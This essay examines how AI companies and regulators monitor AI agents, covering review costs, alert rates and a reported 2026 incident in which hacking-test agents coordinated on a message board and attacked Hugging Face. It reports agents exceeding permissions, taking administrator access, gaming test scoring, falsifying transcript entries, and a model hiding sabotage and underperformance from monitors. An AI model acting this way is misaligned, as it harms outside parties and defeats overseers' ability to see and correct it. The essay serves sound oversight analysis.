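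AI companies cannot review conversations with open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Someone carefully planning violence can switch to one of these models, although the Tumbler Ridge shooter apparently found it easier to use a second ChatGPT account. Monitoring is therefore likely to catch impulsive or careless people more often than careful ones. People who value their privacy and have no violent intentions can switch just as easily, and stricter reporting would give both groups more reason to switch.

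## Can people keep up with monitoring AI agents?

AI companies also have to monitor their own models. An AI agent can work for hours on a company's computers, running programs and changing files, and nobody will read most of what it writes. People can keep up only if software reads it for them. Even then, enough people must have time to judge the software's alerts and be willing to stop an agent that may be doing something useful.

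Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If each wrote a million tokens a day (an assumption, not a company figure), they would produce 22.5 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 90,000 words, so reading everything would take 250,000 people. Paying them $50 an hour for an eight-hour day would cost $100 million a day. A model priced at $0.10 per million tokens could read the same text for $3,000.

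### What developers say they monitor

OpenAI started monitoring whole runs, rather than single actions, after one of its models behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the office messaging service. After about an hour of trying, it also posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up on that step.

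OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows an agent's entire run, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether it may continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the failures they missed to be minor. In one missed failure, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing jobs. OpenAI did not publish what share the safeguards caught.

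Coverage had grown by September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors internal runs of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, in full, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers). It also monitors all outside use in which Astra works with tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags for either.

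Outsiders know more about how much AI companies monitor their agents than about how well the monitoring works. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those flags pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently. That is only mildly reassuring, since employees may notice only the obvious cases.

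### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model not meant for release, could hack. It had intended to seal the test environment off from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test would be scored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

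OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no decision to stop the work |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
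| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic brought down a shared service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator access to it | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data were affected |
| July 19–20 | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the attack |

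The attack ran from July 11 to 13. The alert that exposed it arrived six days after it ended and about 55 days after a team first saw the message board. In June, a tool had raised an alert and people had traced it to the right agents, but they decided that the test could go on, so a shortage of readers does not explain that delay. In early July, the managers responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

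Gaps in coverage also contributed, because OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had concentrated on agents that write code for employees, not on research tests. On July 20, the day staff made the connection to Hugging Face, the company published its account of the long-running model and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That report concerned a different use of its models, but it shows that good results in one part of a company can coexist with trouble in another.

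Anthropic also discovered its own incidents late. It began reviewing transcripts of its cyber tests on July 23 and stopped all such tests that day, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The models had been running without the monitoring Anthropic normally uses against misuse. Both companies had removed safeguards to measure their models' full capabilities, so monitoring was weakest in tests where agents were told to hack.

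OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the claim after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which they did not do in June.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned on two days. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board. Together, the two overlapping sets came to about 1,300 transcripts.

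METR checked how complete the record was by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. The investigators estimated that the record covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Without the later visits, they would have based their conclusions on the much smaller set.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million (an assumption, because OpenAI withheld some of the figures), the whole record was about 2.9 billion words. One person reading 90,000 words a day would need 32,500 days, or roughly 150 working years, to finish it. The three investigators had 18 working days between them. One person could read just the 63,000 messages that were not files in 175 hours, at ten seconds each, but many were in compressed jargon that made little sense without the surrounding transcripts.

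So the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. By the last visit, the agents could process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the assumed 3.9 billion tokens in about ten minutes. That $400,000 would have bought 8,000 hours of human work at $50 an hour, which is less than five years of full-time work for one person. The agents then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators had to check as best they could.

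### One model reading another

The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to find. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says an investigation of this size without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

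More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Those agents were intruders too, and a human reviewer would be very unlikely to treat their approval as permission.

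METR found no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed one. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Using a different company's model might reduce the risk that the monitor and the agent share a weakness.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. METR estimates that agents falsified entries in more than 7 percent of them. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. But false entries limit the accuracy of any monitor that sees only the transcript.

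Chains of thought may also become less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. According to OpenAI, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carry out sabotage without detection.

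These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide things, so they do not show that Astra does so on its own initiative. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules. Still, the results make an uneventful chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The conventional security tools that flagged unusual network activity in June and July remain valuable because they do not depend on an agent's description of its own work.

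### Half an hour for each alert

After the attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

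Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The rule also makes their task easier, because half an hour may be enough to see that something is wrong, even if understanding it takes weeks.

Automated monitoring still needs people to review what it flags. Suppose a monitor flags 1 percent of 30,000 agents for review each day. At half an hour each, those 300 alerts take 150 hours a day, the work of about 32 full-time staff. A large AI company can afford that, but getting those people to take the three-hundredth alert as seriously as the first is harder.

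When models behave better, monitoring alerts can become harder to take seriously, because a larger share of them are false. If one run in 1,000 involves serious misbehaviour and the monitor catches every case but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other runs, about one alert in six is real. If training reduces misbehaviour to one run in 10,000 and the monitor stays the same, only about one alert in 51 is real.

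OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) suggests that AI agents can be made to misbehave less often. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. To keep alerts worth reading, a company would have to reduce false alarms about as fast as misbehaviour declines.

People who use agents outside the AI companies have less help. An agent that asks permission for every action soon becomes tiresome. Someone supervising five agents that each ask once a minute gets 300 requests an hour and has 12 seconds for each.

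An Anthropic study of Claude Code found that experienced users more often let it work without approving each step. They also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users, as The Decoder reports. This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, because a person who watches for trouble can notice more than one who keeps clicking "yes". But among people who reach Claude through their own software, 87 percent of an agent's actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with only 67 percent on complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to see. Over three months, the longest Claude Code sessions also grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45, according to Anthropic, which concluded that effective oversight will need new monitoring tools.

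### The price of checking sooner

The $3,000 a day in the opening example pays for a cheap model to read each agent's output once. If the model reads it at the end of the day, an agent may already have done damage hours earlier. Checking during the run costs more, because a monitor that judges the whole run has to take the earlier steps into account at each check.

Suppose an agent writes *L* tokens and the monitor rereads everything so far after every *k* tokens. It makes *n* = *L*/*k* checks and reads

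*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens

The table applies this to 30,000 agents that each write a million tokens over 24 hours. The last column uses $10 per million tokens, the price of reading with one of the most capable models.

| Time between checks | Tokens read per agent | Daily cost at $0.10 per million | Daily cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 million | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 2.4 hours | 5.5 million | $16,500 | $1.65 million |
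| 14 minutes | 50.5 million | $151,500 | $15.2 million |

Once there are many checks, checking ten times as often costs roughly ten times as much. With the expensive model, checks every 14 minutes would cost $5.5 billion a year. No company would pay that or need to, because suppliers usually charge much less for text a model has recently processed, a monitor can work from summaries of earlier steps, and companies can screen runs in stages, as they do with users' conversations. But these shortcuts may discard the detail that would have shown how two harmless-looking steps were connected.

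OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring Astra's outside use has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Falling token prices will help, although agents may write more as they become cheaper to run.

Even a short monitoring delay can matter when many agents cooperate. According to METR, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the main message board. At that average rate, they could post about 200 messages during a 30-minute delay. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days later, so a 30-minute delay in July would have left time for somebody to stop the test before the attack. The same delay may be too long for an agent that can do serious damage in its first few minutes.

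### Stopping work that may be useful

A company that pauses an agent loses the work it was doing, and most paused agents will have done nothing wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of pausing and *H* the harm from letting a dangerous run continue. Pausing is worthwhile if

*p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and the harm would be $10 million. The company should then pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5 percent. But much of the harm may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm and considers only its own losses, it will wait until the chance exceeds 5 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the harm well in the middle of an incident.

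OpenAI has not said why its staff decided in June to let the test continue, so blaming commercial pressure would be a guess. The company did accept considerable disruption to its work after the attack. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. According to OpenAI, it also paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back one large training run until August 28. Anthropic acted similarly quickly, stopping all its cyber tests on the day it found a problem. Both companies had by then seen how badly such tests could go wrong. Deciding whether to stop is harder when an alert is ambiguous and nothing has yet gone wrong in public.

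Customers add pressure for lighter monitoring because it can interrupt their work. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may slow or stop legitimate work, even work that seems unrelated to hacking. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be asked to review the action before it continues. Elsewhere, the task stops. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, which is a reason to let the agent continue.

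OpenAI plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It deliberately made the first version of the monitor for its long-running internal model cautious, and has already adjusted it. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards, but outsiders cannot check that without knowing how many real cases each version catches. A company that counts complaints about false alarms every day but rarely learns of a missed case could easily weaken its monitoring without meaning to.

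### Regulators with more power than staff

Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

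In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, whose work also includes research funding and policy. If 125 people each read 90,000 words a day and did nothing else, they could follow 15 of the 30,000 agents in the opening example. Anthropic alone is moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

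A regulator can examine how a company monitors its agents and responds to alerts without reading everything the agents write, just as a bank inspector does not need to read every transaction. But it has to know that there is something to examine. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn of it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. The Act's rules also mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a research model that nobody intended to release.

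Outside evaluators could work inside AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. There was already some precedent in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month.

The terms of access can restrict what outside investigators examine, as they did in METR's July investigation. The investigators could request data and interviewed nine researchers, but they could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly. Their agreement did not cover how well safeguards worked or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said that, except where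 noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stood by its findings but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its editing.

Embedded evaluators would at least avoid the delay of negotiating access after an incident. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, whereas an evaluator already inside the company could see an alert the day it came in. But evaluators who rely on the company for data, computing credits and the model used to read the data are only partly independent. They also can't order the company to stop a run unless the company or the law gives them that power. Letting them report to the AI Office without the company's permission would make both more useful, because the AI Office has legal authority but few people, and the evaluators would have better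 access but possibly no authority.

More outside testing also creates more agents to monitor. The three incidents Anthropic reported in July happened in an outside company's misconfigured testing environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Shortly afterwards, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

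A small team could learn a good deal by testing the monitoring instead of reading transcripts. It could insert staged attacks among ordinary runs and record how many reached a human reviewer, how long that took and whether the reviewer acted. If reviewers caught all of *n* independent staged attacks, the team could be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate for attacks of that kind was below about 3/*n*, or 1 percent for 300 attacks.

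A team can stage only the attacks it thinks of. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as what its models did in the tests. It has since added a check modelled on those incidents, in which agents are given a task they cannot complete by permitted means.
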